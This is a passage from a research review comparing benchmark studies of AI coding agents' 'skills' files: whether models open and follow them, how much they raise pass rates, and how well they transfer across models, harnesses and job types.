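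| What differed | Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot and Claude Code, on real commits | 14 |
| Model | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, with the same context file | 13 |
| Model | Best and worst of 12 models, on the same coding tasks | 14 |
| Model | Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with the same sentence | 6 to 53, depending on the sentence |
| Kind of rule | Implementation and testing rules, on real commits | 14 |
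| Kind of rule | Easiest and hardest of six kinds, across 12 models | 12 |
| Task | Button and sidebar tasks, for Sonnet 4.6 | 39 |
| Wording | Best and worst of four sentences | 14 for Opus 5, 54 for Sonnet 5, 20 for gpt-oss-120b |
| Place | Top and bottom of a context file, for Sonnet 4.6 | 6, which may be chance |

A rule's position in a file seems to matter least, though it matters more when another instruction contradicts the rule. The kind of rule matters about as much as the model, and largely the same kinds are hard for all the models. This fits the expectation that a clear procedure works for any capable model, though some rules are harder to follow.

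The results for wording fit the other expectation, that each model needs its own support. They come from a single rule, but the differences between models are large. Replacing the prohibitive sentence with the prescriptive one would add 54 points on Sonnet 5, about 7 on Opus 5 and almost nothing on Qwen3-Coder-Next.

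## Whether models find and follow a skill they are given

An agent sees only a skill's name and description until it opens the file, so an agent that breaks the skill's rules may never have read them. Most tests of skills record only whether the agent finished the task, which doesn't show whether it ignored the instructions or never saw them.

### Scoring the two steps separately

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models open a skill and whether they follow it. The researchers filtered 105,586 public skills from GitHub and added some from two earlier benchmarks, for a total of 79. They then wrote 177 tasks with real files for these skills. The task requests never mention the skill's procedure, and the researchers tried to score only requirements that a strong model would not meet without reading the skill. For example, any strong model can limit the number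 of requests to a web service, but it needs the skill to know that the limit should apply per user and at a specific threshold.

They used three measures:

- Trigger is 1 if the agent opened the skill during the run and 0 if it did not.
- Compliance is the weighted share of the skill's prescribed steps that the agent carried out.
- Boundary is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that the agent respected.

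The combined score is:

Score = Trigger × (0.7 × Compliance + 0.3 × Boundary)

Suppose a skill explains how to remove duplicate customers from a spreadsheet. It requires a backup and the use of a particular matching script, with a weight of 1 each, and a log of the changes, with a weight of 0.5. It also prohibits renaming columns and deleting customers who have open orders, with a weight of 0.5 each. An agent opens the skill, makes the backup and runs the script, but doesn't log the changes and renames a column. Its Compliance is 2/2.5 = 0.8 and its Boundary is 0.5/1 = 0.5, so its score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. An agent that did the same things without opening the skill would score 0.

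Programs check the requirements where possible, and GPT-5.4 judges the rest. When Han and colleagues had the judge rescore 83 runs three times, a single run's score typically varied by about 0.14. Averages over all tasks vary less, but small differences between models still mean little.

### Eight models in two harnesses

Each model attempted the tasks in both Claude Code and Codex:

| Model | Claude Code: opened the skill | Claude Code: compliance once opened | Claude Code: score | Codex: opened the skill | Codex: compliance once opened | Codex: score |
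|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 0.63 | 0.61 | 97% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 84% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 86% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 45% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 68% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.27 | 71% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 0.59 | 0.25 | 65% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
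| Kimi-K2.6 | 34% | 0.58 | 0.19 | 71% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

In Claude Code, the models differ widely in how often they open the skill but very little in how well they follow it afterwards. GLM-5.1 opened it on only a third of the tasks, but then followed it as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did. If GLM-5.1 had opened skills as often as GPT-5.5 and followed them equally well on the extra tasks, its score would have been about 0.62, level with the best. A developer who saw only the broken rules might have assumed that GLM-5.1 was failing to follow the skill and rewritten instructions it had never opened.

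None of the models followed the skills reliably. Even after opening a skill, they carried out less than two thirds of the prescribed steps by weight. The published averages imply that the four models with the lowest opening rates met 37% to 38% of the requirements in runs where they never opened the skill, so some requirements could be guessed without reading it. These models' compliance was about 20 to 27 percentage points higher in runs where they opened the skill, though part of that gap may come from differences between the tasks.

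The same four models opened skills much more often in Codex than in Claude Code, possibly because Claude Code provides a dedicated tool for loading a skill, whereas in Codex the model opens the file like any other. But some models followed the skill less closely in Codex. GPT-5.5's compliance fell from 0.63 in Claude Code to 0.49 in Codex, even though its own developer makes Codex, and Qwen3.6-Max's fell by half. Agents had up to 120 turns in Claude Code and 80 in Codex, which could explain part of the decline, though probably not for Qwen3.6-Max, whose runs were the shortest.

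Han and colleagues conclude that model rankings depend on the harness. Between Claude Code and Codex, GPT-5.5 drops from first to third and Qwen3.6-Max from fifth to last. However, the same four models lead in both harnesses, and the top three scores in Claude Code are too close to rank. The scores changed more than the order did, and Kimi-K2.6's nearly doubled. The Claude Code scores of Qwen3.6-Max, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are also uncertain, because the paper's sensitivity analysis gives values about 0.06 lower, which fit the formula better.

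The study had to leave out Google's Gemini models because the software that passed requests to them renamed or removed fields in the skill-loading tool, so the models couldn't call it. Counting these failures would have made it look as if Gemini models never use skills.

### Putting the skill straight into the prompt

If unopened skills are the main problem, giving the agent the skill's full text at the start should solve much of it. Han and colleagues tested this in Codex by running each model on the same tasks twice, once with the usual name, description and file path, and once with the entire skill in the initial instructions.

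Preloading the skill's text raised the combined score, mostly for models that had often failed to use the skill. Models that already opened nearly every skill gained almost nothing. When Han and colleagues compared only the runs in which a model used the skill both with and without preloading, the scores were nearly the same. Preloading helped models recognise that the skill was relevant, but did not make them follow it more closely.

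Preloading helped most for skills with abstract names, such as "moltbook-validator" and "tdd", and made little difference or worsened results for skills whose names contained obvious keywords. An author whose skill goes unused on some models should therefore try a clearer name and description before rewriting the body. This takes little work and might help on every model.

### Skill types, larger libraries and irrelevant skills

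Agents complied best with skills for file processing, databases and data science, which usually name a particular tool or format. They complied less well with skills for business analysis and software architecture, whose procedures are less specific.

Averaged over all runs, every model respected a larger share of the prohibitions than it completed of the required steps. But an agent can respect a prohibition by doing nothing, or without knowing that it exists. In the runs where the agent opened the skill, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 no longer showed this pattern in Claude Code. Security skills were an exception for the models as a group, because agents carried out a reasonable share of the required safety steps but also did things that the skill prohibited.

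The tests above gave the agent one relevant skill. Han and colleagues installed 9, 19 or 29 unrelated skills alongside the right one in Claude Code. Performance dropped when the library grew from one skill to ten, especially for weaker models, and changed little after that. Agents rarely opened the wrong skill and mostly opened none.

The models that used skills best elsewhere also tended to open them unnecessarily on 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but did not need its procedure. One such task asked for release notes about software that a skill covered. The evidence for this trade-off is thin, because the six models tested differed on only 9 of the 53 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the skill needlessly on 7 of those 9.

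### How much skills raise success rates

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills help agents complete tasks. Its February 2026 results cover 84 tasks in 11 fields, from healthcare to software engineering. Each agent worked without skills, with skills people had selected, or with instructions it had written for itself. Programs checked the final output of all 7,308 valid runs.

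Selected skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding:

| Harness | Model | No skills | Selected skills | Gain in points | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3% | 48.7% | 17.4 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% | 23.3 | 21.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 44.7% | 14.1 | 25.0% |
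| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 44.5% | 13.9 | 32.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6% | 41.2% | 13.6 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 31.8% | 14.5 | 15.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | 16.7 | 11.0% |

The gain in pass rate from skills ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, but 16 of the 84 tasks had lower pass rates with skills than without.

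The current version, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. The average gain is 16.6 points, almost the same as before, but the tasks have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current set with an earlier one of 86 tasks and found only 79 in common, some with different instructions or skills.

All 18 combinations improved with skills, by between 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 25.7 for GLM 5.1. The skills helped most when they contained information the agent was unlikely to work out alone. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from river measurements. With a skill that included the statistical distribution US government hydrologists use, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

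In this version, 13 tasks had lower pass rates with skills. The largest drops were 7.4 percentage points, or 4 runs out of 54, so many of these drops may be due to chance. Li and colleagues read some of the runs and found agents that had followed a heavy or fragile method from the skill when a simpler one would have worked.

Most users should probably expect smaller gains than these, because the skills Li and colleagues chose averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

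### The same model in different harnesses

In the February tests, each model ran only in its own company's harness, so a difference between two rows could come from either the model or the harness. The current version includes three models that ran in two harnesses each:

| Model | Harness | Opened a skill | No skills | Selected skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 99% | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
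| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 92% | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 90% | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 54% | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 68% | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 74% | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |

Each model gained 4 to 7 points more in its own company's harness than in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened skills far more often in Google's harness, which may explain its larger gain. But this can't explain the larger gain for Claude Opus 4.7, which opened skills slightly less often in Claude Code than in OpenHands.

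Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the main obstacle, which seems to contradict Han and colleagues. Part of the disagreement comes from counting, since most SkillsBench tasks come with several skills and opening any one of them counts. The harness also matters. GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 opened skills in 58% to 76% of their SkillsBench runs in OpenHands, about twice their rate in Claude Code in the SKILL-USE tests, so failing to open skills is not a fixed trait of these models. But the median opening rate across all 18 combinations was only about 70%, so in many runs the agent never read the instructions.

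Properly separating the effects of model and harness requires running every model in every harness. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to do this with 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in four harnesses. They will also compare giving the agent hand-picked skills with having it search a library. They have published the design but no results yet.

### Skills that models write for themselves

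In the February results, agents did not benefit on average from writing their own skills, which would have been an easy way to adapt a skill to each model. In the five combinations that allowed it, agents wrote down the procedure they thought they needed and then attempted the task. Their pass rates averaged 1.3 points lower than with no skill. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points and GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. The agents' instructions were often vague, such as recommending a particular data library without explaining how to use it.

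Practitioners object that teams don't write skills this way. An O'Reilly article reports one engineer's argument that a fresh agent that writes a skill and immediately uses it is doing little more than thinking longer before it starts. A team normally writes a skill after it has done the work and corrected the mistakes. The engineer repeated the test with skills based on real debugging sessions and reported much better results, though the article gives no figures. *SkillsBench Review* also concludes that the benchmark's design limits how well it reflects the way people develop and use skills.

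*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection with tests on SkillsBench tasks, using skills made from records of earlier runs. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 51% of runs without a skill, 73% with skills based on five successful runs, and 45% with skills based on five failed runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48%, 74% and 41%. The earlier runs seem to have been on the same tasks, so the gain on new tasks would probably be smaller.

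The current version of SkillsBench has a more elaborate test, in which one agent writes the skill using Anthropic's guide to skill creation and a fresh agent uses it. The results were worse, with pass rates 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill. This doesn't answer the objection, because the writing agent was told not to solve the task and so had little experience to record. In an audit of selected runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of 12 agents never opened the skill. An unopened skill should have little effect on the pass rate, so the audit doesn't fully explain the drop.

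### When almost every model finishes the task

Pass rates can also hide differences between models. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) graded whether agents completed the task separately from whether they followed the skill. The researchers work at Tessl, which runs a skill registry. They collected about 500 skills from well-known organisations and had agents generate about 1,000 tasks from them. They tested 19 combinations of model and harness with and without the skills, for a total of about 38,000 runs.

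One skill concerns Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which replaced its command "huggingface-cli" with "hf". The task is to repair a script that uses the old command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the agent two scores, each out of 100. The score for completing the task depends on whether the repaired script exists and carries out the right downloads and uploads. The agent earns points for following the skill through details such as removing every use of the old command and checking the user's identity with a specific new command.

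Nine of the models ran in Claude Code, which makes them the fairest to compare:

| Model | Task completion: no skill | Task completion: with skill | Following the skill: no skill | Following the skill: with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 96.9 | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 85.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 90.3 | 97.2 | 51.2 | 85.0 |
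| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.3 | 95.6 | 48.0 | 77.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 43.6 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.3 | 94.7 | 46.6 | 73.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 40.1 | 59.0 |

With the skill, these models differ by up to about 8 points on completing the task, but by up to 29 on following the skill. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 were nearly equal on both measures before they had the skill. With it, they differed by only 5 points on completion but by 25 on following the skill.

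This spread is much wider than the one Han and colleagues found in Claude Code among models that had opened the skill. Here the agents knew that a relevant skill was available, but they may not have opened it. Kimi K2.6 took in slightly less text with the skill than without it, while GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each took in about 120,000 more tokens, which hints that Kimi K2.6 often left the skill unread. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.4 in Codex also took in less text with the skill, yet its score for following rose by 23 points. The judge is a Claude model, so it may also have favoured the Claude models.

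The weakest models gained little. Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model from Nvidia that ran in OpenHands, raised its score for following the skill only from 18.6 to 25.2, and completed about half of the work either way. This resembles GPT-5.4 nano's result with the office rules in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. Written instructions seem to help only models above a certain level of ability.

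### Success without following the skill

An agent can do better with a skill and still not follow it. In the February SkillsBench runs, agents in Codex often acknowledged a skill and then solved the task their own way. An agent may also need only one item from the skill. In the flood task, it could pass by taking the name of the right distribution and ignoring the rest. The tests check the final output, so they would count this as a success for the skill.

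Some of the successes came from runs in which the agent never opened a skill, so it was not following a procedure it had read. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code imply that it passed about 55% of those runs, compared with 43% when it had no skills installed. The rate may be higher because it skipped the skills on easier tasks, or because the skills' short descriptions were enough of a hint.

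Jiang and colleagues made the right skill harder to find by increasing the number of available skills from 5 to 100. The share of opened skills that were the intended ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the success rate stayed about the same. A related skill was sometimes enough, and agents that opened the right one could still fail because they ran out of time or lacked software they needed.

Following a skill closely does seem to help, though. Han and colleagues took 779 Claude Code runs in which the agent had opened the skill, and compared each with a run by the same model on the same task without any skills. Agents that scored above about 0.5 on skill use completed more of the task than they had without the skill, and agents that scored lower completed less. Han and colleagues suggest that an agent that commits to a prescribed tool or format and then abandons it halfway does worse than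 if it had used its own method. The comparison can't prove this, because a run that goes wrong for an unrelated reason tends to score badly on both skill use and task completion.

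## Moving one skill unchanged between models

The same skills improved the performance of all 18 combinations of model and harness in SkillsBench, but people had selected those skills and nobody had tuned them to one model. Many newer skills come from an automatic loop. A model attempts some tasks, a second model edits the skill in response to the mistakes, and the loop keeps only edits that raise the first model's score. Such a skill may contain advice that any model can use, or it may mainly correct the habits of the model it was developed on. Researchers test this by giving the unchanged skill to another model, which is called cross-model transfer.

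### Gain and retention

Researchers report transfer in two main ways. The gain compares the target model (the one that receives the skill) with itself, and retention compares it with the source model:

gain = target's score with the skill − target's score without it

retention = target's score with the skill / source's score with the skill

Suppose the source model scores 80 with a skill, while the target model scores 60 with it and 65 without it. The skill makes the target worse, with a gain of −5 points, yet retention is 60/80 = 75%, which sounds like a partial success. Retention doesn't account for the target's score without the skill. It also tends to be low when the target is a weaker model, however good the skill is.

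A skill can fix some tasks and break others, but the gain shows only the net change. *SkillGen* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gain into repairs, which are tasks the model passes only with the skill, and regressions, which are tasks it passes only without the skill. For m tasks, the gain is (repairs − regressions) / m. A skill that repairs 12 tasks in 100 and breaks 7 has the same gain as one that repairs 5 and breaks none, but a company with a working agent would probably prefer the second.

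Neither measure shows whether the target model would have done better with a skill of its own. If a skill tuned on the target would add 20 points and the transferred one adds 5, the transfer has worked, but the model gets only a quarter of the gain it could have had. Comparing the two skills is the most direct way to tell whether each model needs its own version, but few studies do this.

### From a larger model to a smaller one

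*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests four such transfers. Its method treats a skill's text as something to train. A model attempts a batch of tasks, and a second model, the optimiser, reads the traces and proposes a limited number of edits. The edited skill replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a separate set of tasks. The skills stay short; those tuned on GPT-5.5 had 379 to 1,995 tokens after one to four accepted edits.

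For the transfer test, they tuned skills on GPT-5.4 and gave them to two smaller models from the same family:

| Task | Target | No skill | Skill from GPT-5.4 | Skill tuned on the target | Share of the tuned gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 mini | 36.1% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 82% |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 nano | 23.5% | 26.5% | 42.5% | 16% |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 mini | 14.7% | 19.2% | 32.8% | 25% |
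| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 28.8% | 27.2% | 140% |

All four gains are positive. Yang and colleagues highlight the 82%, but in two of the four cases the smaller model got a quarter or less of the benefit it got from its own skill.

*SkillAdam* (2026) describes a similar method that also keeps a record of earlier problems and attempted fixes, and makes smaller edits when recent ones have helped some tasks and hurt others. Its researchers tuned skills on GPT-5.5 with both methods and moved them to GPT-5.4 mini:

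| Benchmark | No skill | SkillOpt skill | Gain | Retention | SkillAdam skill | Gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions (SearchQA) | 75.9% | 80.8% | 4.9 | 92.6% | 78.9% | 3.0 | 90.2% |
| Document images (DocVQA) | 71.4% | 90.4% | 19.0 | 99.1% | 91.2% | 19.8 | 98.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 36.1% | 61.4% | 25.3 | 76.1% | 65.0% | 28.9 | 80.1% |
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | 73.1% | 66.4% | −6.7 | 76.1% | 82.8% | 9.7 | 92.4% |
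| Mathematics | 14.7% | 28.2% | 13.5 | 42.2% | 33.1% | 18.4 | 48.9% |
| Treasury reports (OfficeQA) | 22.1% | 51.2% | 29.1 | 71.0% | 55.8% | 33.7 | 77.4% |

SkillOpt's spreadsheet and household skills both have 76.1% retention, but the spreadsheet skill raises the target model's score by 25 points, while the household skill lowers it by 7. The mathematics skills have the lowest retention in the table, yet they roughly double the target's score.

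The loss on household tasks is uncertain because it amounts to 9 tasks out of 134, and the model attempted each task only once. Also, the no-skill scores come from the SkillOpt paper, so any difference between the two teams' test setups would look like an effect of the skill.

Yang and colleagues also tuned skills directly on GPT-5.4 mini for these six benchmarks, and the model averaged 64.3% with them. With skills from GPT-5.5, it averaged 63.1% using SkillOpt and 67.8% using SkillAdam. On average, the smaller model did about as well with skills from GPT-5.5 as with its own, and on spreadsheets it did much better, at 61.4% compared with 47.5%. Differences in setup between the two papers could account for some of this, but the results are evidence against the idea that each model needs its own skill. They also suggest that a skill's source matters. The GPT-5.4 spreadsheet skill helped GPT-5.4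 mini less than the GPT-5.5 one did, and it had also helped its own source model less.

The content of the skills helps explain why they can work across models. The spreadsheet skill has the agent inspect the workbook's structure first, and then write calculated values into cells because the grader reads values and doesn't recalculate formulas. Models can't be expected to know how the grader works, so the second instruction is useful to all of them. A rule that corrects one model's bad habit would be less useful to other models.

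### Six models using each other's skills

Moving skills from a company's stronger models to its weaker ones is a fairly easy test. Ma and colleagues tried every combination of six models, including small open ones. Their method, SkillGen, has a model attempt tasks, compares the ones it failed with similar ones it passed, and writes a skill that lists what worked and what to avoid. SkillGen then runs the model on further tasks with and without the skill, revises the skill over several rounds, and keeps the best version. It rejects the skill unless the number of tasks the skill fixes exceeds the number it breaks by a set margin.

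The transfer test covered household tasks, simulated science experiments, website tasks and social reasoning puzzles. Each of the six models used the other five models' skills on all four benchmarks, for a total of 120 comparisons of 100 tasks each. The borrowed skill raised the model's score by more than 5 points in 42% of comparisons and lowered it in about 30% (roughly 36 of the 120).

The 70% figure may be too high, because Ma and colleagues replaced each rejected skill with an empty one, which can't lower the target's score, and kept it in the count. If any source model's skill was rejected, more than 30% of the real skills lowered the target's score.

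Models using their own skills had far fewer losses. In the main experiment, eight models ran on the same four benchmarks with skills that SkillGen had made for them, and only 2 of the 32 results were below the no-skill score. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, and some of the 36 losses may be noise, since a loss of 3 points is only 3 tasks, but an increase from 6% to 30% is still large. Borrowed skills probably lower scores more often because SkillGen tests each skill only on its source model, and passing that test is weak evidence that the skill will help other models. A developer who borrows a skill would need to repeat the comparison with and without it on the new model.

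### Skills as callable code

When a skill is written in prose, the target model has to carry out every step itself. A skill can also be a program that the model calls, and *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can share such programs. Its tasks repeat the same work for several items, such as compiling encyclopedia entries on different dog breeds. An agent can write a function that makes the tool calls for one breed, save it once it passes some checks, and then call it for the others.

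Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models each wrote functions for eight hard tasks. Each model then attempted the tasks with each set of functions, including its own, for a total of 16 pairings. In these attempts, the agents could call the saved functions but not write new ones.

With Claude's functions, all four models completed all eight tasks and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. MiniMax's functions were much less useful, and their effect ranged from 18% fewer tokens to 48% more, depending on which model used them. Gemini's functions saved Claude 69% of its tokens but saved Gemini itself only 15%.

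Eight tasks are too few to establish that Claude's functions always work. A model that succeeds 70% of the time would pass all eight about 6% of the time. Success rates also had limited room to improve. Without saved functions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had completed 95% of the benchmark's hard tasks, MiniMax-M2.1 86%, Gemini 3 Pro 76% and GLM-4.7 57%. The differences in token use are therefore more informative than the perfect success rates.

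Code can be expected to move well between models because the target model only has to choose a function and supply the right inputs, and the steps inside then run in the same order for every model. But the experiment had no prose version of the same procedures, so we can't tell from it how much the code itself contributed. Code that runs correctly also doesn't guarantee large token savings. All of MiniMax's saved functions ran without errors in the main experiment, but they reduced its token use by only 11%.

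### From Opus 4.6 to four weaker models

*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) moved prose skills between models from different companies. Its system looks up documentation, code and web pages relevant to a task, writes one to four skills for it, and revises them against its own tests, without seeing the benchmark's tests. On SkillsBench tasks, skills that Claude Opus 4.6 made with this system raised that model's average score from 25.5% to 43.6%, almost as high as its score with the skills supplied by the benchmark.

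Yan and colleagues then gave the same files to Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3, and reported that the skills transferred effectively to these weaker models. Each skill was written for one task and tested on that same task with each model. The models also ran in different harnesses, with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and the other four in Terminus-2.

Yan and colleagues also moved skills made by two rival methods, Memento and AutoSkill. Memento's skills transferred reasonably well, but the weaker models did worse with AutoSkill's skills than with no skill at all. They take this as a sign that AutoSkill's output is tied to the model that produced it. A simpler explanation is that AutoSkill's skills were poor to begin with, since Opus 4.6 itself scored 24.7% with them, slightly below its 25.5% without a skill.

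The results for GPT 5.2 may be more revealing. An appendix gives Claude Opus 4.7 as the model that ran the rival methods. If that applies to the whole study, the rivals' scores on GPT 5.2 also come from skills that a Claude model wrote:

| Method | Opus 4.6: gain over no skill | GPT 5.2: gain over no skill |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Skill Creator | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Memento | 4.6 | −9.4 |
| AutoSkill | −0.8 | −13.8 |

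Memento's skills would then have helped one strong model and badly hurt another. But according to the description of the transfer test, Opus 4.6 wrote all the skills, so the paper is inconsistent about which model wrote them.

### The same skills on thirteen models

The broadest test is AFTER, a benchmark from *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, June 2026). It has 382 tasks from six jobs in technology companies: data engineer, data scientist, generative AI engineer, infrastructure engineer, project manager and software engineer. Its 22 skills cover work such as handling PDF files, querying databases and reviewing statistics. Most tasks (318) need one skill, and the other 64 need two or three.

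The researchers adapted 56 tasks from public sources and wrote 38 themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the other 288, and two people reviewed every task. Each task comes with the right skill attached, so a model can't fail by overlooking it. Programs test the result.

In the first experiment, 13 models attempted the tasks in a single reply, without tools. They had either no skill, a handcrafted skill adapted from public sources, or one that a language model had generated. The table gives the share of attempts that passed every test:

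| Model | No skill | Handcrafted skill | Generated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 47.6% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 44.0% | 39.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 43.2% | 43.7% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.5% | 38.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 37.8% | 38.9% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-122B | 36.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 36.2% | 38.8% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
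| Nemotron 3 120B | 31.9% | 28.1% | 33.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 30.9% | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 26.9% | 27.7% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19.4% | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 15.7% | 15.0% | 18.7% |

The generated skills helped 12 of the 13 models, by 0.9 to 5.3 points. The handcrafted skills helped nine and hurt four, with an average gain close to zero. Belikova and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8 points, but that figure uses whichever version worked better for each model.

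The handcrafted and generated versions of a skill can differ greatly in scope. The handcrafted database skill covers only how to turn an unfamiliar SQLite database into structured data, while the generated one is a general reference with sections on joining tables, speeding up queries and choosing a software library. This broader scope may be why the generated skills helped nearly every model, though the two sets also had different authors. The gains are small, but they fit the first expectation, that one well-written skill can serve many models.

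### Traces from one model or several

Belikova and colleagues next refined skills using traces. A model attempts tasks with the current skill, a second model reads the traces of those attempts and identifies recurring mistakes, and the revised skill replaces the old one if it does better on a validation set. To study transfer, they varied which models the traces came from. Skills refined from several models' traces reached 73.1% accuracy on held-out tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills refined from a single model's traces.

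This is the strongest evidence that varied experience makes a skill easier to share, provided that the combined and single-source skills were built from the same number of traces. If each of several models contributed as many traces as the single source did, the combined skill was built from more traces. Belikova and colleagues write that they fixed the trace budget for each run, which would make the comparison fair, but they give no trace counts for this experiment, so the 13.7-point advantage over the best single source could come from variety, quantity or both.

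Their other comparison of narrow and varied experience doesn't settle the matter, because quantity changes there too. Narrow means one training example and varied means five. They tried five systems for improving skills, all with Qwen 3.5-35B attempting the tasks, and measured the change from the handcrafted skill on new PDF, spreadsheet and presentation tasks:

| System | One example: change on new tasks | Five examples: change on new tasks |
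|---|---|---|
| Hermes | −1.4 | 18.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 8.3 |
| Memento | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| MemP | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | −2.7 | −3.9 |

Three systems did better with five examples and two did worse, so more varied experience does not always help. With a single example, EvoSkill's skills raised scores by 14.9 points on the training tasks but lowered them by 2.7 on new ones.

### Changing the job

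A skill can also fail to transfer when the model stays the same but the work changes. Belikova and colleagues refined the PDF skill separately for project managers and data scientists. The project managers' version raised scores on their tasks by 11.7 points, and the data scientists' version raised scores on theirs by 6.2. When they swapped the versions, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

The project managers' tasks use PDF files to prepare summaries for executives, while the data scientists' tasks extract data from them for analysis, so advice that improves one kind of output can spoil the other. The result covers only one skill and two jobs, but both swaps did harm, compared with about 30% of the swaps between models in SkillGen. A company that shares one refined skill between departments should probably test it in each, even if they all use the same model.

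### The model behind the skill

Studies disagree on whether the strongest available model should write the skills. *SkillCraft* suggests it should, because Claude, the most successful of the four models without saved functions, also wrote the most useful functions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the author matters more than the ability of the model using the skill. In SkillGen, however, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B produced the best skills for household tasks on average, and GPT-5.4 Nano produced the best ones for science experiments. Belikova and colleagues also found that skills transferred better when they were derived from weaker models' traces.

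These results may be compatible, because one model attempts the tasks and produces traces, then the same model or another turns those traces into a skill. A weak model makes more mistakes, which can reveal steps that a strong model would take without being told. Turning those mistakes into good instructions or working code still requires a capable writer. Yang and colleagues varied only the writer. When GPT-5.5 edited the skills for GPT-5.4 nano, the smaller model gained 19.0 points on spreadsheets, compared with 11.9 when it edited its own. The best combination might be a strong writer working from a weaker model's traces, but none of these studies tests whether skills made that way transfer between models.

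In a two-by-two test, two models each write a set of skills, and each then works with both sets. This separates the effect of the model that wrote a skill from the effect of the model using it. *Work2Skill* (2026) applies this design to skills made from screen recordings of people using desktop software. A model examines the video, the mouse and keyboard actions, and the names of the buttons, then writes instructions that leave out details specific to the recording. It does not try the skill out while writing it, so the skill can't be tuned to one model's mistakes, as a skill from SkillOpt or SkillGen can.

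In the main experiment, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Qwen models each used skills they wrote themselves. They gained 4.7 to 10.5 points on one benchmark and 3.1 to 7.5 on another. These gains measure the value of the recordings, which all four models could use, rather than how well skills transfer between models.

### The distance between two models

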